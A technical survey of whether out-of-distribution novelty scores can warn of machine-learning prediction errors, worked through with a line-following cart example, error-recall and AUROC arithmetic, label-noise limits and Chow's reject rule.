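# Theoretical limits on what input novelty can reveal about prediction error

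## Novelty scores, prediction errors and the claim that connects them

A novelty score rates how different an input to a machine-learning model is from the model's training data. Many authors call it an out-of-distribution score. Engineers use such scores as alarms in systems where a wrong prediction can do harm, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. A program can compute novelty immediately from the input alone, whereas a prediction usually can't be checked until somebody learns the true answer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the reasoning behind these alarms, which is that a network must be good on inputs similar to its training data and should do badly on others.

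The idea that a model is probably wrong on unfamiliar inputs is at least three decades old. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) treated novel inputs as an important potential source of error in industrial neural networks, and tested a measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Theorists have since learned a good deal about when this inference fails and what assumptions it needs to hold.

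### A camera, a controller and a fallback

Suppose a driverless cart follows a painted line across a factory yard. A camera on the cart takes an image x, and a neural network f turns the image into an estimate f(x) of the cart's offset, which is its distance in metres to the left or right of the line. A controller steers by that estimate. The true offset is y. Suppose also that the controller's designers have proved that the cart stays on its track as long as f(x) is always within half a metre of y. That condition is a perception contract. The proof assumes that the condition holds, so the network has to satisfy it.

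Nobody can check the contract while the cart is moving, because that would require a reliable reading of y, and a cart that had one would not need the network. So the engineers add a monitor, a rule that accepts or rejects each prediction at run time. The monitor computes the novelty score s(x) and compares it with a threshold t. If the score is at or below t, the controller keeps steering by the network's estimate. If the score is above t, a fallback controller takes over, which may simply stop the cart.

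A prediction error, for the cart, is an estimate more than 0.5 m from the true offset. (For a classifier, a network that picks one label from a list, it is simply the wrong label.) Since one and the same image can go with different true offsets, what matters for a given x is how often the estimate is wrong. This is the conditional error rate:

η(x) = Pr( |f(x) − y| > 0.5 | x )

Part of that rate may be impossible to remove. If the yard has two identical lines two metres apart, a close-up of one may fit two offsets equally well. No estimate lies within half a metre of both, so even the best network fails on half of such images. Label noise is the randomness in the correct answer that remains once the input is fixed, and the Bayes error is the error rate that the best possible predictor still has because of it. Bishop (1996) explained in the handbook chapter *Neural Networks* that the best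 possible classifier picks the class with the highest probability given the input. If that probability is 0.7, the classifier errs on 30% of such inputs.

The training distribution P generates the pairs of images and true offsets that the engineers collected, say on dry summer days, and the test distribution Q generates the pairs that the cart meets in service. P_X and Q_X are the corresponding distributions of images alone. An input is in-distribution if it comes from P_X and out-of-distribution if it comes from some other input distribution, so the label depends on an image's origin rather than its appearance. The support of a distribution is the region of input space where its probability lies, and where two supports overlap, the same image could have come from either distribution.

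Winter changes the images but not the offset that goes with a given image, which is covariate shift. If somebody paints over the line, the right answer becomes "there is no line", which a network that outputs only metres cannot give. This is semantic shift, in which an input's true label is not among the model's possible outputs. A knock that turns the camera by a few degrees is worse than either, because the images may look much as before while each now goes with a different offset.

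Suppose now that someone fits the cart with a precise positioning system, which supplies the true offsets, and records 1,000 images, with these invented results:

| | Within 0.5 m | Off by more than 0.5 m | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, s(x) ≤ t | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Rejected, s(x) > t | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Error recall, the share of all prediction errors that the monitor rejects, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. That figure means little by itself, since a monitor that rejected every input would reach 100%. Lift over random rejection corrects for this by dividing error recall by the share of all inputs that the monitor rejects. Here it is 40% / 10% = 4, compared with 1 for a monitor that rejects at random. Lift also equals the error rate among rejected inputs divided by the error rate among all inputs, which here is 20% / 5%. So a novelty monitor beats random rejection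 exactly when η is higher, on average, among the inputs it rejects than among all inputs.

Both measures depend on the threshold, but the AUROC does not. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. People who test novelty detectors usually treat out-of-distribution inputs as the positive cases, whereas for the cart the positive cases should be prediction errors. The same score can be good at detecting one and bad at detecting the other, which is Guérin and colleagues' main objection to the usual tests.

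### What the scores measure

The most direct scores use a statistical model to estimate input density, which is how much probability P_X places near x, and treat low density as high novelty. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) describe the usual threshold, chosen so that, for example, 95% of the training distribution counts as normal. They also argue that the method rests on strong assumptions that its users don't state. A distance score instead uses the distance from x to the nearest training images. Many monitors compute that distance from the network's features, the numbers that its inner layers produce. One version that Guérin and colleagues tested fits Gaussian distributions to the features and measures distance relative to the spread of the data in each direction.

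Classifier confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to its own top class. Researchers often use low confidence as a sign of novelty, but unlike the other scores, confidence measures how far the classes overlap at x. Bishop recommended using it to handle this overlap, an approach called the reject option. Most misclassifications should occur where the largest class probability is low, so a system may do better to decline to classify those cases and pass them to a human expert.

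A classifier can be confident about a novel input and unsure about a familiar one, as a one-dimensional example shows. *Neural Networks* (Bishop, 1995), a conference paper on dependable systems, considers two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance. The probability of class 1 is then 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is a linear function of x. If the class means are +1 and −1, the variance is 1 and the classes are equally common, then a = 2x. At x = 0 the confidence is 0.5, its minimum, although inputs are denser there than anywhere else. At x = 10 the density is below 10⁻¹⁸ and the confidence is 0.999999998. The classifier's probabilities are exactly right for these two distributions.

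### Why sparse data weaken trust

The reasoning behind novelty detection is at its clearest in a textbook of 1995, where Bishop, in *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, started from the quantity that training makes small. Take a network trained by least squares, which means that an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the average squared gap between output and true value is as small as possible. Let the number of training examples grow without limit. Write m(x) for the mean of y among all cases with input x, and v(x) for the variance of y among them. Adding and subtracting m(x) inside the square gives

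(f − y)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Averaging over y at a fixed x removes the middle term, because m − y averages to zero. What remains, apart from a constant factor, is

E = ∫ (f(x) − m(x))² p(x) dx + ∫ v(x) p(x) dx

where p is the density of P_X. The second integral is label noise, and no setting of the weights affects it. Training works only on the first, and there the factor p(x) sets the price of a poor fit.

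Suppose one training image in a thousand shows the yard at dusk, and the network is off by one metre on each of those. This adds 0.001 × 1² = 0.001 m² to E. An error of about three centimetres on each of the other 999 daytime images would add just as much. Removing either error would therefore lower E by the same amount, and where p(x) is zero, correcting an error would not lower E at all. Bishop concludes that departing from m(x) raises E heavily where data are dense and hardly at all where they are sparse, so an estimate of p(x) can serve as a basis for error bars on the network's predictions.

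The part of the claim about dense regions depends on conditions that Bishop spelled out. The data set must be large enough to approximate an infinite one, the network flexible enough to represent m(x), and the optimisation good enough to find the right minimum. The part about sparse regions is weaker than it may look, because a missing penalty removes a reason to trust the output without giving any reason to think it wrong. A network trained in daylight may do perfectly well at dusk because what it learned carries over.

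The poor fit also matters little while dusk stays rare. If the cart moves to an evening shift, where one image in ten shows dusk, the contribution of dusk images to the average squared error rises from 0.001 to 0.1 m². This factor of 100 is the density ratio, the density of an input under Q_X divided by its density under P_X.

There is also a quantitative version, which Bishop conjectured in 1994 and which Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, took up a year later, with Bishop among them. They split the variance of a prediction into a part that comes from uncertainty about the weights and a part that comes from label noise. For models that are linear in their weights, they showed that where data are plentiful the weight part is roughly

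noise variance / (N p(x) V(x))

with N the number of training examples and V(x) the size of the neighbourhood on which the prediction at x draws. In the simplest such model, which just averages the targets inside separate bins, this is the familiar rule that the mean of n measurements has 1/n of the variance of one. In simulations the inverse of the weight variance followed the data density closely, for a small neural network as well as for the linear models.

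This supports density as a measure of reliability, but Williams and colleagues pointed out a serious limit. The relation holds at best where data are dense, and there the noise is much larger than the effect of density. In a bin with 100 examples, the variance from uncertainty about the weights is 1% of the noise variance, and in a bin with 10,000 it is 0.01%, so a hundredfold difference in density changes the total variance by less than 1%. Where data are sparse, which is where a monitor is most needed, the proportionality breaks down. A model that assumes the same noise everywhere can even become highly confident around a single stray training example.

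### Three questions inside one claim

"Novelty warns of error" combines several claims, which the 1,000 images in the table help to separate. The monitor accepted 30 errors, some of which may have occurred on images just like those in the training set. No novelty score, however good, would have caught those. The first question is therefore whether errors occur without novelty, and how many.

Others of the 30 may have happened on images that came from a new distribution but got low scores. Perhaps the engineers chose a bad score, or perhaps no score could have done better. In the second case, the problem is whether novelty can be detected at all, and impossibility theorems show that under some conditions no algorithm can learn to detect it.

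The monitor also rejected 80 images for which the network's estimate was fine. All of them may have been novel, with snow on the ground or a low sun. This raises the question of whether detected novelty implies an error. If it often does not, the monitor will keep the cart stopped for much of the winter.

A detector can succeed on one of these points and fail on the others. One that recognised every out-of-distribution image would still miss every error on a familiar image, and would stop the cart for snow that the network handles well.

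### How strong a promise

In its strongest sense, the claim that a monitor works means that the estimate lies within half a metre of the truth for every input x with s(x) ≤ t. The perception contract requires this guarantee, but no amount of test data can establish it without an assumption about the untested images. A common assumption is a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the true offset could jump by any amount between two nearly identical images, a good estimate on one would be no evidence of a good estimate on the other.

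A guarantee on average applies to a whole distribution. For example, the guarantee might be that at most 1% of the images the monitor accepts carry a prediction error. Generalization error in learning theory is this kind of average. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the probability of a wrong output on a random draw from the data distribution. The average is the same however the errors are distributed among the images. At 30 images a second, an hour of accepted images is 108,000 images, and a 1% error rate gives 1,080 errors, or 36 seconds' worth. Those errors might do no harm if they were scattered singly over the hour, but the cart could crash through a wall if they all came in a row.

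Theorems about averages refer to a hypothesis class, which is the set of functions that a learner may output. For the cart, it is every function that the network can compute under some setting of its weights. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how rich that set is. For functions that answer yes or no, it is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "yes if x exceeds c" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. A problem is realizable if some function in the class makes no errors. It is learnable if there is a single algorithm whose expected loss, the average penalty for its mistakes, approaches the best achievable for every allowed distribution as training data grow. An algorithm that fails on even one allowed distribution does not qualify.

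The least demanding claim is that the novelty score is usefully correlated with error. This means that, on the data tested, errors are more common where the score is higher, and the lift is above 1. Evidence for this is easy to find. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. A score that rose with brightness would have been informative about error. But an alarm that rejected images at a factor of 2 would have rejected about four correct predictions for every wrong one, and these figures don't show how fog would affect accuracy.

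## Counting the errors that even a perfect novelty detector misses

Suppose the engineers replaced the cart's novelty score with a perfect detector that always identifies which distribution an image came from, rejecting every out-of-distribution image and accepting all the others. No real detector can do this where the supports overlap, but the hypothetical one helps sort missed errors by cause. If it misses an error, the problem is using novelty as the warning sign, and a better score would not help.

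Let π be the share of inputs in service that are out-of-distribution. Let e_out be the error rate on those inputs and e_in the error rate on the rest. Then a share π·e_out of all inputs are novel and get a wrong prediction, and a share (1 − π)·e_in are familiar and get a wrong prediction. The perfect detector catches all of the former and none of the latter, so

error recall = π·e_out / ((1 − π)·e_in + π·e_out)

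A perfect novelty detector rejects only novel inputs, so its precision (the share of its rejections that are errors) is e_out. It accepts only familiar inputs, so the error rate among accepted inputs is e_in, regardless of π.

If e_in = 5% and e_out = 80%, the network is sixteen times as likely to be wrong on a novel image as on a familiar one.

| Novel share π | Error rate over all inputs | Error recall | Lift over random rejection |
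|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% | 6.4 |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% | 13.9 |
| 0.1% | 5.08% | 1.6% | 15.8 |

At π = 1%, 100,000 images include 1,000 novel ones with 800 errors and 99,000 familiar ones with 4,950 errors. The detector catches 800 of the 5,750 errors. Familiar images supply most of the errors despite their low error rate because they are so much more common. Recall reaches one half only when π/(1 − π) equals e_in/e_out, which here happens when about 6% of images are novel.

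Lift, by contrast, rises as novel images become rarer. When they are rare, an alarm is strong evidence of an error, but alarms are so few that most errors happen without one. A monitor can therefore have a lift of 14 and still let 86% of the errors reach the controller.

A real detector also raises false alarms. Suppose it recognises 95% of novel images and, with the usual threshold, wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones, regardless of whether the network is right about them. If half the images are novel, 76% of its rejections are errors. At π = 1% the figure falls to 17%, because the detector now rejects about five familiar images for every novel one. The detector's error recall is then 17.5%, slightly above the perfect detector's, but only because rejecting 5% of familiar images at random also removes 5% of the errors among them.

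The same arithmetic can reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble with a single detector for recognising AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alarms are correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's. The ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

### Why balanced benchmarks flatter novelty monitors

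Researchers usually test a novelty detector by mixing ordinary test images with out-of-distribution images, often in similar numbers. That puts π, the share of novel images, near 50%, although nobody has measured that share in service. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that in-distribution inputs typically make up most of the data a detector meets. With the error rates above and the same detector and network, the perfect detector's recall falls from 94% on the benchmark to 14% in a yard where one image in a hundred is novel.

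Reporting the AUROC instead does not remove the problem. For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC for prediction errors is

½ × (1 + error recall − share of correct predictions rejected)

At π = 50%, the perfect detector rejects 17% of correct predictions, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.88. At π = 1%, it rejects almost none, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.57, not far above chance. Its AUROC for detecting novelty is 1 in both cases.

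A monitor that rejects too much can also score well on a test set full of errors. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is often used to choose a threshold. In the balanced example, a monitor that rejects every image has an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.11 when π = 1%. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* when they tuned thresholds by F1. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected the whole evaluation set. They attributed this to the imbalance between right and wrong predictions in the tuning data.

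They also found that thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the same threat the monitor would later face. Adding a mixture of other threats did not work as well, and was sometimes worse than tuning on in-distribution images alone. A benchmark that tunes and tests on the same kind of shift therefore gives the monitor a second advantage that it may not have in deployment.

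### Out of distribution and out of model scope

Guérin and colleagues proposed that monitors instead detect out-of-model-scope inputs. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it predicts correctly, so an out-of-model-scope input is any input the model gets wrong, wherever it came from. Retraining the cart's network may change its scope even if the training distribution stays the same.

The two targets differ on novel images that the network gets right and familiar images that it gets wrong. Under semantic shift, they differ only on the familiar images it gets wrong, because every prediction on a novel image is wrong.

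Guérin and colleagues also think that wrong predictions are easier to define than out-of-distribution inputs. It is unclear, for example, how bright a photograph must be before it counts as out-of-distribution. Even ordinary test images seldom lie between training images in a high-dimensional space, so in their view only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. Anyone with a labelled data set can check whether a prediction is wrong. However, their definition assumes one true answer per input, so it does not fit the image of two identical lines, where η(x) lies between 0 and 1.

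The experiments measured the gap using three in-distribution image sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each was paired with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three contained new classes, three contained the original test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to make a network fail. Testing two network architectures on these 27 pairings gave 54 scenarios.

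The researchers knew the origin of every image, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. For new classes, its precision was 1 because a network can't correctly label a class it wasn't trained on. But its median error recall over the 18 new-class scenarios was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of them. Both recall and precision were lower for altered images and adversarial examples. Precision fell because the networks classified many of those images correctly.

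The recall formula accounts for the new-class result. With e_out = 100% and as many novel images as familiar ones, recall is 1/(1 + e_in). Dang and colleagues, who used the same data sets and architectures, report that one of the networks had test accuracies of 92% on CIFAR-10, 73% on CIFAR-100 and 89% on SVHN. The formula then gives recall of 93%, 79% and 90%. If only 1% of images came from new classes, recall would be 11%, 4% and 8%. Guérin and colleagues meant their experiment as a criticism of novelty detection, but its balanced test sets allowed higher recall than test sets with few novel images would have.

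A milder shift also lowers precision. In an equal mixture of original CIFAR-10 images and ones brightened by a factor of 3, a perfect detector would catch 88% of the errors. But it would reject every brightened image, including the 55% that the network still classifies correctly.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Two used the network's features. One was the Mahalanobis distance, the Gaussian distance score described earlier. The other was Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes around the training features and rejects inputs whose features fall outside them. The other four monitors used the network's outputs. Two of these were the top-class probability and an "energy" score that combines the raw scores of all classes. The remaining two were the same scores computed after applying ReAct, which clips unusually large activations.

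The monitors ranked differently depending on whether they had to find prediction errors or out-of-distribution images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for out-of-distribution images. The benefit of clipping was also clearest for errors. An engineer who picked a monitor by its novelty results could therefore miss the one that finds the most errors.

Whether a monitor is meant to detect novelty or error affects which data should be used to build it. A training image that the network misclassifies is in-distribution by definition, so a novelty detector should learn to accept it, but an error monitor should not. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its mean error recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its mean precision stayed at 0.68.

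### The same scores on both tasks

Other researchers have tested whether the same scores are good at detecting both novel inputs and prediction errors. The largest early comparison came from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They argue that the usual novelty test rewards a score for accepting familiar images even when the classifier gets them wrong. For a classifier with 73% accuracy, a monitor that perfectly separated right from wrong predictions would have an AUROC of only 0.865 in a novelty test with new classes, because it would treat the 27% of familiar images that the classifier gets wrong just like the novel ones.

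Jaeger and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked wrong predictions above right ones, separately for each source of failure. These are some of their results for a vision transformer, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are AUROCs for detecting prediction errors, given as percentages, so 50 is chance.

| Test images | Top-class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
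|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 90.3 | 83.0 |
| Corrupted images | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 81.8 | 57.6 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 94.3 |

The distance score ranks first only on new classes, where every novel input is an error. It does worst on unseen varieties, such as a breed of dog that was missing from the training data, because these images can be novel even though the classifier can still choose the correct class. For these images, Jaeger and colleagues also averaged the error rate among accepted predictions over all thresholds. The average was 7.0% for the top-class probability and 15.8% for the distance score.

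The new-class row leaves out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, to isolate how well each score handled new classes. That is a sensible way to study one source of failure, but the 94.3 therefore omits the very errors that a perfect novelty detector would miss. Over the whole benchmark, which included camera-trap photographs and tissue slides, no method from the literature beat simple confidence baselines across the range of failures.

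More recent work mostly agrees. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that in earlier evaluations, elaborate alternatives rarely outperformed such baselines at detecting failures, and that feature-based scores are aimed more at out-of-distribution inputs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on four image collections. Scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting misclassified in-distribution images for both network types studied. Other families of scores were best at detecting a shift, and the best family depended on the network and on how far the new images were from the old ones.

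Both studies score the two tasks separately. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, put familiar and novel images into one test, in which a monitor should accept only familiar images that the classifier gets right. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, they averaged the error rate among accepted images over thresholds, counting every novel image as an error:

| Score | New classes similar to the old | Very different images |
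|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 20.3% | 36.8% |
| ReAct | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 22.1% | 34.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 34.0% | 46.5% |

Some novelty scores beat confidence when the novel images are very different, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, but confidence beats all three novelty scores when the new classes resemble the old ones. The mixture again contains a large share of novel images, which favours the novelty scores.

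Li and colleagues recommend accepting a prediction only if it passes a separate threshold on each of two scores. Adding the best novelty score to confidence improved the result from 36.8% to 31.3% on very different images, but only from 20.3% to 19.6% on similar ones. These gains are optimistic because the method picks the best pair of thresholds on the test data, where a second score can never hurt. In a more realistic trial, they chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the novel set and then tested on handwritten digits. The F1 for accepting correct predictions was 24.4 with confidence alone and 26.0 with both scores. The two scores would have reached 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the digits.

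### What novelty detection was meant to cover

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that a detector shouldn't be faulted for missing errors it was not designed to catch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) starts from the fact that any safety claim holds only for a stated operating context. On this view, the detector is meant to flag when the system has left that context. Errors that come from the model's own limits, such as failing to learn a traffic sign, are a separate category, which engineers need to handle by other means. Aviation regulators have also asked for this sort of monitoring, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of runway detection.

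*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also argues for keeping the tasks separate, but makes the opposite complaint. Many supposed novelty detectors measure a classifier's uncertainty, and the paper argues that a classifier can be uncertain about an input that is not out-of-distribution. Judging such scores by prediction errors would not make them better at detecting novelty.

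The defenders can draw a good argument from this accounting. Suppose it snows overnight and the share of novel images jumps from 1% to 50%. Without a monitor, the cart's error rate rises from 5.75% to 42.5%. With a perfect novelty detector, the error rate among accepted images is 5% on both days. The detector's recall is only 14% on an ordinary day, but when conditions change, it keeps the error rate among accepted images at the level the engineers measured before deployment. This benefit would be hard to see in recall averaged over a mostly snowless year.

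Evidence suggests that this division of labour can work outside image classification. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studies guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe prompts and responses of a language model. A guard model may miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training data. A small guard model combined with a novelty detector caught more of these failures than a guard model twenty times as large did alone.

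This reply does not support the broader claim, which many researchers make. Jaeger and colleagues point out that most papers on out-of-distribution detection for classifiers give their main purpose as catching the classifier's failures. If novelty covers only one class of failure, someone still has to show that the in-distribution error rate, e_in, is small enough. It is too large for the cart, because at 30 images a second, a 5% rate gives the controller an average of 1.5 bad estimates every second, all on images that a perfect novelty detector would accept.

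## Errors from label noise and ambiguous inputs

In the yard where one image in a hundred was novel, 4,950 of the network's 5,750 errors fell on familiar images. Label noise is one cause of such errors, and novelty can't be relied on to find them because a novelty score, such as input density, depends only on the images. If the offsets paired with those images change, the errors change but the score doesn't.

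### Changing the labels but not the score

Suppose a score s(x) depends only on x and on P_X, as do input density and the distance in raw pixels to the nearest training image. Suppose also that a two-class classifier f predicts the more probable class at every x. Its conditional error rate η(x) is then the probability of the other class, which can be any function of x with values below one half. Each choice of η gives a different label distribution but leaves the images, the scores and the best classifier unchanged, so with enough data, retraining on the new labels would lead back to f.

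The score's success at ranking errors does differ between the worlds. A random error falls at x with a density proportional to η(x)p(x), and a random correct prediction with a density proportional to (1 − η(x))p(x). If η is constant, these two distributions are identical and every score has an AUROC of 0.5. In general, let e be the average error rate, and let q(x) be the share of inputs that score lower than x, with ties counted as half. Then

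AUROC = ½ + Cov(η, q) / (e(1 − e))

where Cov is the covariance over inputs from P_X, which is positive when η and q tend to be high together. To derive this, draw two inputs x and x′ independently. The AUROC exceeds ½ by the average of η(x)(1 − η(x′)) × sign(s(x) − s(x′)), divided by 2e(1 − e). The part that contains η(x)η(x′) averages to zero, because swapping x and x′ only reverses its sign. In the part that remains, averaging the sign over x′ gives 2q(x) − 1, and q itself averages ½.

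A novelty score s beats chance exactly when the error rate η(x) rises, on the whole, with the score's rank. If η falls as s rises, the same score does worse than chance. Often 2e − η(x), where e is the average error rate, stays between 0 and one half for every input. Replacing η(x) with it then keeps the average error rate the same but turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

It is reasonable to object that real labels are not arbitrary and that there is no reason to expect errors where the data are dense. But that is a claim about how labels relate to images, and unlabelled images can't support it. The argument also doesn't cover scores that use the network's features or class probabilities, because training on labels shaped those.

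For the cart, suppose that half of all images come from a loading bay and half from the open yard. The bay images look much alike and so have a high density, while the yard images have varied backgrounds and a low density. Loading in the bay makes the camera mount sway by an amount that cannot be determined from the image, and the estimate there is off by more than half a metre 18% of the time, compared with 2% in the yard.

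Out of 1,000 images, the bay then has 90 errors and 410 good estimates, and the yard has 10 errors and 490 good estimates. The best possible score ranks every bay image above every yard image. Of the 90,000 pairs of one error and one good estimate, it ranks 90 × 490 = 44,100 correctly and ties on 41,800. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 65,000 / 90,000, or about 0.72. A density score ranks the yard images above the bay images instead, so its AUROC is about 0.28. A monitor that rejects the more novel half of the images catches 10 of the 100 errors, a lift of 0.2. An engineer could fix this by reversing the score, but would need labels to know that it should be reversed.

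Density can fail this badly even in examples that aren't contrived, such as Bishop's example of two overlapping Gaussian classes. The input density and the error rate both peak at the midpoint between the classes and fall steadily with distance from it. Using low density to predict errors therefore ranks the inputs in exactly the wrong order, giving an AUROC of 0.20, while the best possible score reaches 0.80.

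### The ceiling on any score

The covariance in the formula is largest when the score puts inputs in the order of η itself. This gives an upper limit for any score that is a function of the input:

highest AUROC = ½ + (average of |η(x) − η(x′)|) / (4e(1 − e))

where x and x′ are again two independent inputs. The limit depends on how unevenly the errors are spread. The average error rate is 10% in every row below.

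| Error rates | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10% on every input | 0.50 |
| Evenly spread between 0% and 20% | 0.69 |
| 2% on half of the inputs, 18% on the rest | 0.72 |
| 40% on a quarter of the inputs, 0% on the rest | 0.92 |
| 100% on a tenth of the inputs, 0% on the rest | 1.00 |

A monitor can reach an AUROC of 1 only if the model is either always right or always wrong on each input, as Guérin and colleagues' definition of a model's scope assumes. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.7 may therefore be close to the best possible or rather poor, and its users can't tell which without some idea of how η varies.

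### Noise and scarce data in regression

Bishop's analysis of least-squares training split the expected squared error at x into two terms,

(f(x) − m(x))² + v(x)

where m(x) is the mean true value at x and v(x) is its variance, the label noise. Novelty can bear only on the first term, because a shortage of training data near x may leave f(x) far from m(x). The variance v(x) is a property of the yard and the camera, and it would be the same if the engineers had collected a million images like x or none.

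If v(x) is the same everywhere and the network has learned m(x), the errors are random, and no function of the input can rank them, however much data or computing power its designers have. A monitor can then avoid errors only in proportion to the number of inputs it rejects, as random rejection would.

The engineers can, however, use labelled data to detect noise that varies from image to image. They take images that the network did not train on, compute the squared gap between its estimate and the true offset for each, and fit a second network to predict that gap from the image. The second network's output approximates the sum of the two terms. They could not fit it with images alone, because computing the gap requires the true offsets.

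A novelty score can find only errors from scarce data, and only some of those. This is because, in Williams and colleagues' formula, the variance from uncertain weights is inversely proportional to input density where data are plentiful.

The two terms add up in the squared error but not in the error rate, which is the share of estimates more than half a metre off. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 m and the network has learned m(x) exactly, the error rate is 4.6%. If there is no noise and f(x) is 0.25 m away from m(x), the rate is zero. With both together, it is 16%. A shortage of data may therefore do much more harm in parts of the yard where the noise is high.

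A density score does rank noise errors well when the noise is strongest where data are sparse. If the open yard had the 18% and the loading bay the 2%, the density score would reach the full 0.72. This pattern may well be common. For example, low light makes a camera's picture grainier, and the cart's training set has few images from dusk. But collecting more data can break this link. If the engineers respond to the alarms by adding dusk images until they make up half of the training set, the density at dusk becomes high and the alarms stop, but the graininess and the errors it causes remain.

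### Images that do not determine the offset

v(x) can be large even when nothing about the yard is random, because two different positions of the cart can produce the same image, as with the two identical lines two metres apart. Given a close-up of one line, the true offset is one metre to the left or right of some midpoint. If both are equally likely, m(x) is the midpoint and v(x) is 1 m². A network fitted perfectly by least squares predicts the midpoint, which is a metre from both possible offsets, so it breaks the perception contract on every such image. A network that always predicts the left-hand offset has twice the expected squared error, 2 m², but breaks the contract only half the time.

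A thousand more close-ups like these would raise the density around x and make the image look more familiar, but the same two answers would still be possible. Giving the network the previous few images or a count of wheel turns would help, because either would show which line the cart had been following. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that variation that looks irreducible in one model can become predictable in a richer one with additional hidden variables. What counts as label noise therefore depends on what the network gets as input, and so does the AUROC ceiling.

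Ambiguity is common in ordinary photographs too. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, show objects from more than one class but have only one label. Li and colleagues, who argued that uncertainty and novelty are different things, used other researchers' annotations to find such pictures. Classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet pictures, and scores based on that uncertainty could barely distinguish them from pictures of new classes (AUROC of about 0.6). Li and colleagues consider this a flaw in the scores, since the ambiguous pictures are in-distribution. For catching errors, it looks more like a strength, because a classifier that must choose between two defensible labels will often choose the one that the data set counts as wrong.

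### Chow's reject rule

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the rule that does take label noise into account. Let a wrong prediction have a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. Accepting the prediction at x has an expected loss of η(x), and rejecting it has a loss of c, so rejecting exactly when η(x) > c minimizes the expected loss at each x. The rule therefore also minimizes the overall expected loss, and it does not depend on the density p(x).

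With two classes and c = 0.2, a system should answer only if one class has a probability above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the system does not need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because it should answer in both cases. A monitor can therefore work with inaccurate probabilities, as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold.

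Suppose that a bad estimate has a loss of 1 and stopping the cart has a loss of 0.1. Without a monitor, the average loss per image is 0.10. Chow's rule stops the cart in the loading bay and lets it run in the open yard, for an average loss of ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.06. A novelty monitor that rejects the half of the images with the lowest density stops the cart in the open yard and lets it run in the bay. Its average loss is ½ × 0.18 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.14, which is worse than having no monitor.

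People who find it hard to say how bad a rejection is compared with an error can instead minimize errors while answering a fixed share of inputs, or answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate among them acceptable. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy for either goal is still to accept inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, although the system may have to choose at random whether to accept inputs exactly at the threshold. The result also holds for a poor classifier, provided that the threshold applies to that classifier's own expected loss. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as the expected loss also works, and they call such a score a proper uncertainty score.

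They also gave two ways to learn such a score from labelled examples. One fits a function to the classifier's observed losses, much like the second network for the cart. The other trains the score directly so that sorting inputs by it puts errors towards the end. Both converge on the right ordering as the amount of data grows, if the score can take any form. But the result is only as good as the labelled examples near x, and there may be none in a snowy yard.

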